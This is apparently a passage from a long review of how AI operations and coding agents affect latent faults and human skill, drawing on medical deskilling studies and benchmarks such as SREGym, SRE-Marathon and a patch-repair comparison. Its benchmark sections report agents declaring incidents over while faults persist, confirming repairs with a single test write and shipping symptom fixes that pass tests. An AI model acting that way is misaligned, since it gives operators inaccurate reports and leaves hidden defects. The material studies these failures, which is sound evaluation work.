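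Feeling safer after a lucky escape can be reasonable. Suppose an engineer thinks a fault is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous, and that a dangerous fault has a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster in each incident. After ten incidents without a disaster, the probability that the fault is dangerous falls from 50% to about 26%. But this holds only if each incident was left to end on its own. If an agent restarted the system all ten times before a disaster could happen, a dangerous fault would have produced the same record as a harmless one. The ten restarts would then be good evidence that restarting works, but the probability that the fault is dangerous should stay at 50%.

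### Rewarding people for reporting small failures

Some organizations collect reports of near misses. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report them to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes details that could identify the reporter, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalize an accidental violation if the person reports it promptly. The regulator pays for the system but doesn't run it, so people don't report their mistakes directly to the body that could take away their licence.

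The system removes much of the personal risk that kept the nurses quiet, and it gives the reports to analysts whose job is to read them. It shows that people will report small failures in large numbers if an organization makes reporting safe and worthwhile. The number of accidents the reports have prevented is harder to estimate, because aircraft, training and traffic control all improved over the same decades. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, since an increase may only mean that more people are willing to write them.

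Tucker and Edmondson saw a smaller version of this in the hospitals, where managers were more likely to hear about problems when they were present on the unit. They suggest that an organization that wants to learn should value a "noisy complainer", who fixes the immediate problem and also tells the manager and the supply department about it. Companies may need to value operations agents for doing the same, since judging an agent on how rarely it disturbs people discourages it from reporting problems.

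### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In 1983 the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a paper about the people who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator therefore gets the hardest cases but no longer gets practice from the routine work. As Great Circle explains the argument, pilots know less about what the aircraft is doing at any given moment, and over the years they get less practice at flying it.

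Bainbridge also anticipated signal loss, noting that an automatic controller can hide a developing failure by compensating for it, so nobody notices the trend until the controller can no longer compensate. She proposed that the automatic system monitor for unusual changes as well as correct them.

She wasn't arguing against automation. Airlines have partly managed the problem with frequent mandatory training in the skills that routine flights no longer exercise. Great Circle recommends similar training for software engineers, in which they investigate a fault with their AI tools switched off. It also cites Fred Hebert's observation that vendors present AI coding tools as partners for the engineer but AI operations tools as a replacement for the work. If customers use the tools as advertised, operations engineers will lose more practice than programmers.

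### Two studies of endoscopists

Medicine offers the most direct test so far of whether experienced professionals get worse after working with AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

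In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The doctors had 28 years of experience on average. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

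*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. It tracked how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory result.

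| | Poland, experienced | Norway, experienced | Norway, less experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Later detection rate without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio, later against before (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that doctors were less likely to find a growth than before. The detection rate of the less experienced Norwegian doctors rose, but most of the rise disappears in the odds ratio of 1.03, which adjusts for which doctor did each examination. Several doctors with low detection rates did very few examinations in the last phase.

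The Polish result could have causes other than AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists trends over time, differences between patients and the season as possible explanations, since the study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without the tool. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers detection, but more of them were men, which raises it. The odds ratio of 0.69 is adjusted for both. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, so the groups may have differed in ways the analysis couldn't correct for. In *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

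The two results can also both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had become less attentive without the markings on the screen, but hadn't lost the ability to find adenomas. The AI also didn't raise the detection rate of the experienced Norwegians. They may never have relied on it, in which case using it wouldn't have made them worse at finding adenomas without it.

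In both studies, the doctors still did every examination themselves, and the AI only pointed things out on the screen. An operations agent could investigate an incident from start to finish, which would leave people much less practice, possibly for years instead of months. The studies also measured routine examinations, while Bainbridge was concerned about rare, difficult cases.

### Learning with an AI assistant

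People who are still learning may have more to lose from AI assistance than experts. In 2026 Anthropic published a randomized trial in which programmers learned an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. Those who had the assistant scored lower on a quiz, and the gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill closest to finding a root cause. The quiz came straight after the task, so the trial measured learning in one session, not the loss of existing skills.

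*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which people worked on logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again. They asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone. People who ask for help may differ from those who don't, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups.

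*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, those whose practice looked more like AI use improved more slowly. This pattern did not appear among users linked to the rosters of elite contests that ban AI. One explanation is that those contests select people who use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it. The study inferred AI use from practice records, so it can't establish that AI caused the slower progress.

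*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled studies repeatedly find that people perform better with AI while their ability without it stays flat or declines, but that the outcome varies a lot with how the interaction is designed. The paper doesn't claim that AI is eroding learning at scale, because controlled studies are too small to show that and companies' usage data shows what people produce but not what they learn.

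### Incident response at Anthropic

Palcuie, who uses Anthropic's Claude models to investigate Claude outages, questions what an engineer learns when Claude finds the error and suggests a rollback, and the engineer approves it. He calls this "the learning problem" and says he hasn't resolved it. In his view, senior responders are good because they have been through earlier outages and watched other people debug them. Junior engineers who never handle the easy incidents may be badly prepared for one that the model can't fix.

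Claude's servers cache intermediate results so that they don't have to process a whole conversation again for each new word. When the cache fails, the servers have to redo that work, and requests roughly double on the graph just as errors appear. Each time, Claude concludes from the graph that demand has risen and the company needs more servers. Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times. He says written instructions can cover this case, but Claude will still confuse correlation with causation in others. Extra servers might well relieve the errors, and then nobody would have a reason to look at the cache. Palcuie recognizes the pattern because he has seen it many times, but he expects a newcomer would believe Claude's explanation.

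Palcuie found similar weaknesses in the reports that engineers write after an incident. Claude produces a readable draft but names a single root cause, when there are usually several contributing factors. It also lacks the history of the system, such as why nobody tested a backup database. He says unchecked drafts lead to "a loss of truth" when they spread through a company. His team now has Claude mark uncertain points, and a person must settle each one before the report becomes official.

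Claude has also found causes that Palcuie would have missed. On New Year's Eve, it investigated a rise in server errors and traced them to requests that each contained exactly 22 images. The requests came from about 200 accounts, which were part of a group of roughly 4,000 created in the same period, most of them still unused. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have looked only at the errors and filed a bug report. These examples come from one engineer at a company that sells the model, and he doesn't say how often Claude found the real cause.

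### What people do with the time they save

Palcuie hopes AI will take over the standard mitigations so that engineers can work on prevention. He says senior engineers at large technology companies get promoted for making a whole class of incidents impossible, not for fixing incidents. Repenning and Sterman found the reverse at one company, where a project leader told them that "our culture rewards the heroes".

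Many engineers report that agents save them time. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes getting a message at ten in the evening about 44 tests that had stopped running. Claude traced the problem, which would once have taken an hour of work, to a setting that someone had switched on that morning. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI newly enables them to do. About 45% described doing familiar work faster, and 37% described work that had been beyond their reach. Some had also learned new skills. The question covered only gains, so the answers can't show what the developers had stopped practising. Neither source measures how much of the saved time went into removing the causes of failures.

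Palcuie also gives a reason why it might not. Companies give on-call duty for a critical service to a small team rather than to a hundred engineers who would each do it once a year. They want the people who get woken up to spend their working days fixing whatever woke them. Palcuie says "you don't get the pain anymore" if an agent answers the alerts.

At Du Pont, people put the time they saved into prevention, which worked until the company wanted to use the savings elsewhere. A team member had predicted that once the problems became rarer, the company would move people to other work and the problems would return. Company-wide job cuts then limited the team's ability to expand the programme, and the manager who had led it took early retirement.

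## Controlled tests of AI agents on live software systems

Palcuie has seen Claude mistake a failed cache for a rise in demand, but he doesn't say how often it makes such mistakes. Researchers can count them in controlled tests, because they plant each fault themselves and can check afterwards whether it is still there.

The researchers deploy a real application, such as an online shop made up of twenty small services, on Kubernetes, software that spreads programs across many machines and restarts them when they crash. A load generator simulates customer traffic. The researchers inject a known fault, for example by making one service listen on the wrong network port, and give an operations agent access to the logs, metrics and controls. The agent investigates and makes whatever changes its permissions allow. When it reports that it has finished, or runs out of time, a program checks the state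 of the system.

### What counts as success

The value of a test depends heavily on that last check. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of several tests. AIOpsLab passes a mitigation if every service is up afterwards, and ITBench passes it if the alert has cleared. According to *SREGym*, a script that just keeps restarting programs can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 mitigation problems, because restarts clear the alert without fixing the defect. A developer who used that score to choose or train an agent would therefore reward it for restarting programs even when the defect remains.

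*SREGym* is stricter because its program checks both that the service has recovered and that the planted fault is gone. An agent can still succeed by luck, but even then the fault is normally gone.

### Repairs that follow a wrong diagnosis

The test contains 90 problems. The agents were Stratus, designed for operations work, and the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex. Each agent attempted every problem three times in a quiet system and three times amid unrelated disturbances, such as a program that crashes and recovers on its own. An agent first submits a written diagnosis, which another language model grades against nine yes-or-no questions. The agent then tries to restore the service without learning whether its diagnosis was right.

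Correct diagnoses ranged from 38.1% to 72.6% of runs, and successful mitigations from 40.4% to 78.5%. The table shows the runs without disturbances.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful mitigation | Mitigation success after a correct diagnosis | Mitigation success after a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 89% | 62% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 68% | 22% |
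| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 76% | 35% |

With the disturbances included, mitigation succeeded in 68–89% of runs with a correct diagnosis and 22–62% of runs with a wrong one. Problem difficulty probably explains some of this gap, since a problem that is hard to diagnose may also be hard to fix. The same results imply that 16–36% of successful mitigations, depending on the agent and the conditions, followed a wrong diagnosis.

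*SREGym* offers two explanations for successful repairs that follow a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes the agent recognizes a familiar symptom and applies an action that works, without understanding the cause. At other times it notices that the failure has persisted, forms a new hypothesis and tries again. The best evidence for this self-correction comes from Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 in runs without disturbances, where it averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. In the other three Stratus set-ups, the number of attempts hardly changed, although the agent read more of the system's records after a wrong diagnosis. It is unclear how many successes each explanation accounts for.

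Either way, the planted fault is gone, so these successes are evidence that agents can repair a fault without understanding it, but not that hidden faults build up. They could still cause harm later if a company files the agent's first diagnosis as the incident report. The report would then pair a working repair with a wrong explanation, and the next person to see the symptom may start from that explanation.

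One exception is a group of overloads with two contributing conditions: a faulty setting that triggers the overload and a resource limit that produces no errors of its own. Agents sometimes restored service by correcting the setting and restarting the programs, but they almost never discovered the limit. In those runs, the limit probably remained in place after the service recovered.

The failed attempts show that all the agents tended to settle on the first plausible abnormality they found. In one problem, the shop's front end lacked a setting it needed, but no run of Stratus or Claude Code inspected the front end. Stratus found a different service with a low memory limit and blamed that. In another problem, a database had an invalid password. One run mentioned the password command several times as a possible cause but still blamed a shortage of memory. An agent that acts on such a diagnosis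 raises a memory limit that was not the problem, leaving the fault in place and adding an unnecessary change to the system.

### Newer models and repairs that don't last

The models in that test date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. Fu and colleagues tested newer ones in October 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. They ran 3,000 trials on 20 tasks, with an hour for each trial. The applications were an online shop, a business-management system and a workplace chat system with 45 services.

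Of these tests, this one comes closest to distinguishing mitigation from repair. After the agent stops, fresh traffic runs for three minutes while a program measures errors and delays. The program also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to test whether the fix holds. The agent fails if it changed something outside its task or damaged protected data. The best configuration passed 64.3% of the time. Averaged across all reasoning-length settings, the pass rates were 59% for GPT-6 Astra, 54% for Opus 5.5 and 44% for Fable 5.1.

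These figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because the tasks differ and the check is harder to pass. The breakdown of roughly 1,900 failures is more useful, though its counts are approximate because the paper's totals differ slightly. In about 780 failures, or about a quarter of all trials, the agent's change was in place when the agent declared success but did not survive a restart or the next trigger. In about 300 failures, a planted fault was still at its original setting.

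Twelve of the tasks contained more than one fault. In 595 trials of these tasks, the agent made only some of the changes in the reference solution. It declared the work complete in 549 of those trials, but only 15 of the 595 passed. This is the most direct evidence in these tests that an agent can leave a latent fault in place and report that the incident is over.

In a variation on one task, Fu and colleagues had a hidden process restore a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent checked its repair with a single test write, which went through in the brief gap before the fault returned, and then reported success. In the other 6, it reported the fault as unresolved. In all 17 runs of the normal version of the task, the agent repaired the fault and reported this correctly.

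Agents made every change in the reference solution in 1,638 trials, but only 59% of those trials passed. In about half of the failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, for instance while a queue was still draining. In most of the others, it made a further change that broke a safety rule. The pass rate was 39.2% at the lowest reasoning setting and 43.8% at the highest, a difference that chance could explain, while the average cost more than doubled.

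Deliberate shortcuts seem to have been much rarer than honest mistakes. Four language models graded the trials for cheating, which includes knowingly substituting a temporary recovery for a lasting fix. They put between 0% and 3.2% of trials in the most serious class. But the share they flagged as at least suspicious ranged from 15% to 68%, so the low rate of serious cheating is also uncertain.

None of this shows that people would do better. Human administrators did far better than the best automated method in DBA-Bench, a test on live databases that Fu and colleagues cite, safely repairing 93.4% of scenarios against 17.9%. But how often people repair the cause of an incident they see, which is the share *p* in the model of latent faults, depends on habit and time as well as ability. An expert in a test knows that the task is to repair the fault, whereas the nurses whom Tucker and Edmondson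 observed were often able to deal with a cause but went back to their patients instead.

### Sixty faults in an hour

In those tests, the agent is told that something is wrong and gets one task at a time. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead left the agent in charge of a running application for 90 minutes. About sixty faults arrived during the first hour, at an increasing rate, and on average about six were active at once. Nobody told the agent when a fault began. Every two minutes, it received the full history of alerts and had 110 seconds to investigate and act. It could keep notes in a workspace.

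An agent could earn up to three points for each fault, which the researchers converted to a score out of 100. It earned the first by reporting an incident that included one of the fault's alerts, the second by naming the faulty service and the exact component responsible, and the third by repairing the fault. It had to earn the points in that order. The best of the ten methods scored 41.3, nearly all of it for reporting and locating faults.

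A fixed script with no AI repaired 2.4% of faults while they were active, the highest rate of any method. The script looks up each type of alert in a table and then restarts the service, rolls it back or adds copies of it. The best AI methods repaired 2.3%.

Nearly every method that acted regularly directed more than half of its actions at a service with an active fault, but the remedy usually didn't work. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, took 46 actions, 44 of them aimed at faults it never repaired. In another run, Claude Code identified the right service after a bad release, then made two useless configuration changes and proposed a third that the test's safety rules rejected. It rolled the release back two minutes before the fault was due to end, which was too late to take effect.

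As the load increased, the agents filed many more reports without taking many more actions. ReAct's report entries rose from about 4 per two-minute turn to 36. ORBIT, an agent that Tian and colleagues designed to keep track of incidents between turns, went from 13 to 152 and never acted on the system. Many of these entries updated existing incidents, but an on-call engineer couldn't read 152 entries every two minutes. An agent can therefore document every fault and still leave people unable to find the important ones.

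The 2.4% repair figure is a poor estimate of how often operations agents remove causes. Tian and colleagues chose inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and limited each run to less than $8. The test also withdrew each fault after 4 to 12 minutes. Most methods needed about three minutes to notice a fault, and their median time for a successful repair was between 7 and 13 minutes, depending on the method. Many faults must have disappeared before even a competent agent could repair them.

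Tian and colleagues also ran ReAct with only five or ten faults and left each one in place until the end. It repaired 50% of the faults when there were five and 18% when there were ten, compared with 0.6% in the long runs. Other conditions differed too, including the machines and the time between turns, but the results suggest that much of the failure in the long runs came from pressure and lack of time.

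In the five-fault runs, ReAct repaired half of the faults but correctly located only a fifth, so at least three in ten were repaired without a diagnosis scored as correct. The test accepts only exact names, so it may have rejected some correct diagnoses that were worded differently. But it can also count a fault as repaired if the symptom disappears and stays away, without inspecting the faulty code or setting. Some of the repairs may have been mitigations that lasted until the run ended.

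Each run had a counterpart with the same faults but no agent, to compare how many customer requests failed or were slow. The results ranged from 77% to 151% of the no-agent level, so some agents left customers worse off than if they had done nothing. The method that reached 77% repaired no faults. It may have relieved symptoms without fixing their causes, or the result may have been due to chance, because there was only one no-agent recording to compare it with.

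### Right answers with a wrong account

Several tests ask only for a diagnosis, and many of them score it by whether it names the faulty service. An agent that always blamed the database would sometimes be marked correct. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) argues that this kind of scoring can't distinguish reasoning from "keyword luck".

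OpenRCA 2.0 is a test that also records the path from each fault to its symptom. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents tested on it named a correct service 76.0% of the time but followed a verified path only 61.5% of the time. Lu and colleagues found a similar gap in 5,000 diagnoses by nine types of agent. Even when the agents found the source, they were worse at describing how the fault moved between services than at listing the services it reached. In one failed run, the agent arrived at the faulty service but didn't look at its metrics, then went back to the service showing the symptom and blamed that instead.

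Better procedures can prevent some of the agents' mistakes. Lu and colleagues catalogued the recurring ones, such as ignoring evidence already retrieved, and added two safeguards against them. The share of faults that the agents located correctly rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the agent and the test.

Scoring is more difficult when an incident has several causes. *ITBench-AA* (27 May 2026), a diagnosis test from Artificial Analysis, deducts points when an agent names the true cause and then adds others. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47%, according to Hugging Face. The penalty discourages agents from listing every service they have seen. But in the payment case, an agent that named both the unlimited cache and the unrestrained retries could lose points if the answer key listed only the cache.

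In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested language models on documents instead of a live system. They collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, removed sentences that revealed the cause, and asked the models to predict the cause and mitigation. They read 375 predicted causes and 375 predicted mitigations from three models. Only 26.4% of the causes and 25.9% of the mitigations were right, and just 7 of the 375 causes matched the original precisely.

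The models were older, such as GPT-4.1, and the task may be close to impossible. In one incident, customers couldn't attach files to support requests because Google had reconfigured a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. Nobody could work out that cause from a summary of the symptom. The model's diagnosis was a failure in the file-upload function, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database", which mostly restates the problem.

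That answer nevertheless scored well on the usual automatic measures, which compare the wording of a prediction with that of the real report. Tran and colleagues explain that engineers often describe a cause in the form "A due to B", where A is the visible effect. An answer that repeats A but gets B wrong still shares many words with the correct one. Training agents on such a score would teach them to present symptoms as causes.

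### Testing the four claims

Short tests can measure how often an agent declares an incident over while its cause remains, which is one factor in the build-up of faults. In the model of latent faults, this helps to estimate *g*, the share of silenced incidents that lead to a root-cause repair. The results of Fu and colleagues suggest that *g* is well below 1 even for recent models, at least on difficult tasks. But the researchers told the agents to repair the fault and chose the mix of faults. In a company, a developer might also finish the repair the next day. Until someone measures *p* under ordinary working conditions, nobody can say whether *g* is higher or lower than *p*. Tests of agents on code repair have the same limitation.

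None of these runs lasts long enough for faults to accumulate. Most of the tests start a new system for each problem, so any fault an agent leaves behind is gone before the next one appears. Faults can overlap in the 90-minute runs, but the test removes each one within minutes.

Such tests don't measure the loss of diagnostic evidence, though this would be easy to add. In *SREGym*, agents issued about 19 to 28 read-only commands before their first change. Claude Code and Codex then used commands that restart services for 29–40% of their changes. The final check tests whether the system works, but not what evidence the restart destroyed or whether the agent had saved any of it.

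The conditions for suppression bias are already visible. Of the 90 problems, 13 (14%) involve kinds of failure that earlier tests didn't include, such as faulty disks. In the quiet runs, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 solved about 82% of the familiar problems and 59% of the new ones, so new kinds of failure made up about 28% of what it left unsolved. An engineer who handled only the unsolved problems would see about twice the share of new failures. Claude Code solved both kinds at nearly the same rate, and new kinds made up 15% of its unsolved problems, so the skew toward new failures depends on the agent. These figures also concern novelty, whereas suppression bias concerns severity, so a test would need to measure the damage from each incident to detect it.

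Skill loss is out of reach, because no people work alongside the agents.

### A months-long experiment

To test accumulation directly, researchers would have to run the same system for months with and without an agent and count the latent faults in each copy. Tian and colleagues already use parts of this method. Their schedule delivers the same faults in the same order to every run, including some in the form of ordinary code and configuration changes that pass the usual tests. The main change would be to leave each fault in place until somebody repairs it.

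Both copies would need engineers, because almost any agent would look useful compared with nobody. One team would work as usual, and the other would have the agent answer its alerts. Neither would know which faults the researchers had planted. Every week, the researchers would inspect the code and settings, without relying on alerts, and count the planted faults that remained. They would also have to look for new faults that either team had introduced, such as a memory limit raised for no good reason.

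In the earlier illustrative model, the system whose agent never repairs a cause has 61 latent faults after 26 weeks, compared with 20 in the system without an agent. One pair of systems would probably be enough to detect this difference. If a tenth of the silenced incidents led to a repair, the system with the agent would have about 32 faults, or 12 more than the system without one. Confirming that smaller difference would take several pairs, because two identical systems would often differ by about six faults by chance if faults arrive and disappear at random. Giving both systems in a pair the same faults reduces the role of chance but doesn't eliminate it.

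After six months, the researchers could swap the teams and switch the agent off. If the engineers who had worked with the agent took longer to find causes in the other team's system than that team had, skill loss would be a likely explanation. To measure signal loss, the researchers could give outside engineers the records from each copy and ask them to find the cause of the same planted fault. The researchers could also run another copy with no engineers and no agent, resetting it after each fault, to see how severe each incident becomes when nobody intervenes. Comparing these incidents with the ones that reached people would reveal any suppression bias.

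The AI would cost far less than the engineers. At the $8 limit that Tian and colleagues set for a 90-minute run, six months of continuous operation would cost about $23,000 per system, though stronger models would cost more. Researchers could save some of the engineers' time by introducing faults more often than they occur in a real company, but this wouldn't make people lose their skills any faster.

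The experiment could include a second group of teams that use the agent but have hours reserved for repair work. Comparing the two groups that use the agent would help settle the disagreement between the two feedback models. An experiment with fixed team sizes would still not measure the effect of the staff cuts that Repenning and Sterman often saw.

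## Controlled tests of AI agents that repair code and simulated organisms

When researchers plant a fault in a live system, they know its root cause. For most bugs in real software, nobody knows the cause in advance, so someone has to judge whether a patch removed it or only stopped the crash. Automatic tests often pass in either case, so an agent that relies on them can leave a latent fault behind.

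### How a patch can pass every test

libsndfile is a library that programs use to read audio files. In one compressed format, the header of the file gives the size of each block of sound, and the decoder unpacks the block in groups of eight samples per channel. If a damaged or malicious header gives a size that doesn't divide evenly into such groups, the decoder writes past the end of the memory set aside for the samples.

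A programmer could add a check inside the decoding loop so that the loop stops before it reaches the end of the memory. The programmer could instead add a check where the library reads the header, so that the library rejects the file. Either change prevents the crash, but with the first, the library still accepts an invalid block size, and any other code that relies on it is still exposed.

Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, gave this bug to two AI agents. OpenAI's Codex put its main guard in the decoding loop, where the crash occurred. Earlier in the run, it had worked out the right header check but dropped it after reading more of the surrounding code. Kumushi, which Wang and colleagues built, put the check where the library reads the header.

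Developers usually test a security patch by replaying the input that caused the crash and running the project's existing tests. The replay covers only one route to the defect, and the existing tests evidently missed it. Fuzzing tests the patch more thoroughly by making many small changes to the crashing input and looking for variants that still cause a crash. But a clean result only means that the fuzzer found no other route in the time it had.

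### What experts saw in patches that passed

Wang and colleagues compared the agents on 178 known vulnerabilities in 30 open-source projects written in C or C++. Both agents used GPT-5.2. Patches that passed the crash replay, the project's tests and 12 hours of fuzzing went to human raters, who were graduate students with research experience in software security. Three raters worked out the cause of each bug and labelled each patch a root-cause fix or a symptom fix, without knowing which agent had written it.

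| | Kumushi | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed the crash replay and the project's tests | 175 | 174 |
| Patches that also passed 12 hours of fuzzing | 152 | 153 |
| Root-cause fixes, according to the raters | 129 (84.9%) | 119 (77.8%) |
| Symptom fixes, according to the raters | 23 | 34 |

The raters favored Kumushi over Codex, although the automatic checks showed no clear difference between the two agents. On the 144 bugs for which both agents had a surviving patch, the raters preferred Kumushi's in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, and called the other 37 a tie. Such an uneven split would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.0065), but the gap between 84.9% and 77.8% is small enough to be due to chance.

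Of the patches that passed the crash replay and the project's tests, 32% of Codex's and 26% of Kumushi's failed fuzzing or were rejected by the raters. The true shares of symptom fixes may be somewhat lower, because fuzzing sometimes triggers a different bug. Even so, a company that merged every patch that passed the replay and the tests would have left many defects in its code and recorded them as repaired.

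The comparison between the agents is less reliable because the people who ran it had built one of them. Kumushi also received a ranked list of suspicious functions and guidelines on writing good fixes, while Codex received neither. Kumushi cost an average of $4.02 per bug and Codex $0.86. Pairs of raters agreed on the label for 81% of Codex's patches and 86% of Kumushi's, so deciding whether a patch fixes a symptom or a cause is partly a matter of judgment.

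Codex did better on a bug in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. A program crashed while running, but the fault was in the compiler that had translated it. The compiler had made one instruction a byte longer without correcting a jump, which then landed in the middle of that instruction. Kumushi, whose methods couldn't trace the crash to the compiler, added a guard at the crash site. Codex wrote a tool to read the compiled program, spotted the extra byte and corrected the compiler.

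People write symptom fixes too. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that found them to be common even among developers who know the code well, so they told raters to treat the official patch only as a reference. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) describes an example from Apache InLong, a system for moving data. The official patch for a flaw disclosed in 2023 left open a second route with the same root cause. Some patches by language models closed that route as well, although nobody had asked the models to look for it. The maintainers fixed it in June 2026 after the researchers reported it. Overall, the models were still limited at repairing this kind of flaw. The raters in Wang and colleagues' study didn't grade the developers' patches, so the results can't show whether agents fix symptoms more often than people do.

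### Tests that are harder to satisfy

Functional tests, which check that a program still does its job, are especially weak evidence that a security flaw is gone. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) examined 319 patches that language models wrote for vulnerabilities in Java programs. Of these, 33 passed every functional test but left the program open to attack. That is 10.3% of all the patches, but nearly 30% of those that passed the functional tests. Among patches for permission flaws, 35% worked but were insecure.

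*P2Patch* (2026) proposes attacking each patched program with a new exploit of the same flaw. If the new attack works, the patch has blocked one way to exploit the flaw without fixing it. Fu and colleagues used a similar check on live systems.

Agents can also write their own tests, but an agent that has misunderstood a bug may write a test with the same misunderstanding. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to write better tests. They collected repairs known to be wrong and rewarded the agent when its tests caught them. The share of wrong repairs that its tests accepted fell from 27% to 13%, and the tests also accepted more of the correct repairs. The agent's success rate on the first attempt rose from 35.2% to 43.0%. An agent's tendency to accept symptom fixes therefore depends partly on what its developers choose to reward.

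### Restoring health without finding the fault

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, tested the same problem outside software. They built simulated organisms in which 20 genes respond to three external signals, raise or lower one another's activity, and together determine three measurable traits. Each organism has one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity, which pushes at least one trait out of its healthy range. The gene names are invented, so a model can't rely on memorized biology.

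An agent can run up to 31 experiments. In each one, it can block or boost genes, or switch on signals, and see how the traits respond. It must then name the faulty component and the type of fault before proposing a treatment. This order prevents it from trying treatments until one works and then inventing a diagnosis to match.

All seven language models were better at restoring health than at finding the fault. The table shows their scores on 20 organisms of medium difficulty, along with those of a simple script that blocks each gene once and adds up the effects.

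| Agent | Health restored | Fault diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 35% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 90% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 7.5% |
| Simple script | 70% | 10% |

The diagnosis scores include half marks for naming the right component but the wrong type of fault. Doing nothing scores 15% for restored health because, in a few organisms, the trait is so close to its healthy range that random noise can push it back in.

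A treatment can work without a correct diagnosis because one change can compensate for another. For example, if a stuck gene overstimulates a second gene that controls the unhealthy trait, blocking the second gene returns the trait to normal while the first gene stays stuck. In SREGym's tests on live software, by contrast, the planted fault was normally gone after a successful repair, even when the diagnosis was wrong. The organisms are also fairly easy to treat, because each is designed so that at least one change to a single gene or signal will work. The script's 70% shows that a treatment can succeed with little understanding.

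Lack of effort doesn't explain the poor diagnoses. When Gogleva and colleagues compared sessions by the same model, diagnoses were no more accurate in those with more experiments. Missing evidence explains few of the poor diagnoses, since the available experiments were enough to identify the fault in 53 of the 60 organisms in the wider study. For 43 organisms, at least one other fault would have produced the same initial symptoms, but some experiment could rule it out. Agents ran such an experiment in 91% of their sessions on these organisms. In those sessions, they typically ran 16 more experiments after the first one, yet they diagnosed the fault correctly only 30% of the time.

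To find out what went wrong, Gogleva and colleagues gave the models records of real investigations and asked them to choose between two possible faults. When the models were also given the result each fault would produce in every experiment, they chose correctly 88–100% of the time. When they had to work out those results themselves, their accuracy fell to 51–74%, which at the lower end is no better than guessing. The models could find the decisive result in a long record, but they struggled to work out what it would have been if the other fault were the cause.

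Agents gave the right diagnosis 71% of the time when they had both raised and lowered the activity of the true cause, but only 4% of the time when they had tested it in just one direction. They were always wrong when they had never tested it.

This is a correlation, because the agents chose their own experiments. An agent that already suspects the right gene has good reason to both block and boost it, while one that suspects the wrong gene may test the true cause only once as it works through the whole list. The correct suspicion could therefore explain both the thorough test and the correct answer. The pattern holds within each of the seven models, so it isn't just a difference between strong and weak models, but it may also arise because some faults are easier to notice than others. Researchers could test whether two-way testing helps by requiring it for every suspect in a random half of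 the sessions. Agents would still have to choose their suspects, since testing all 20 genes both ways takes 40 experiments.

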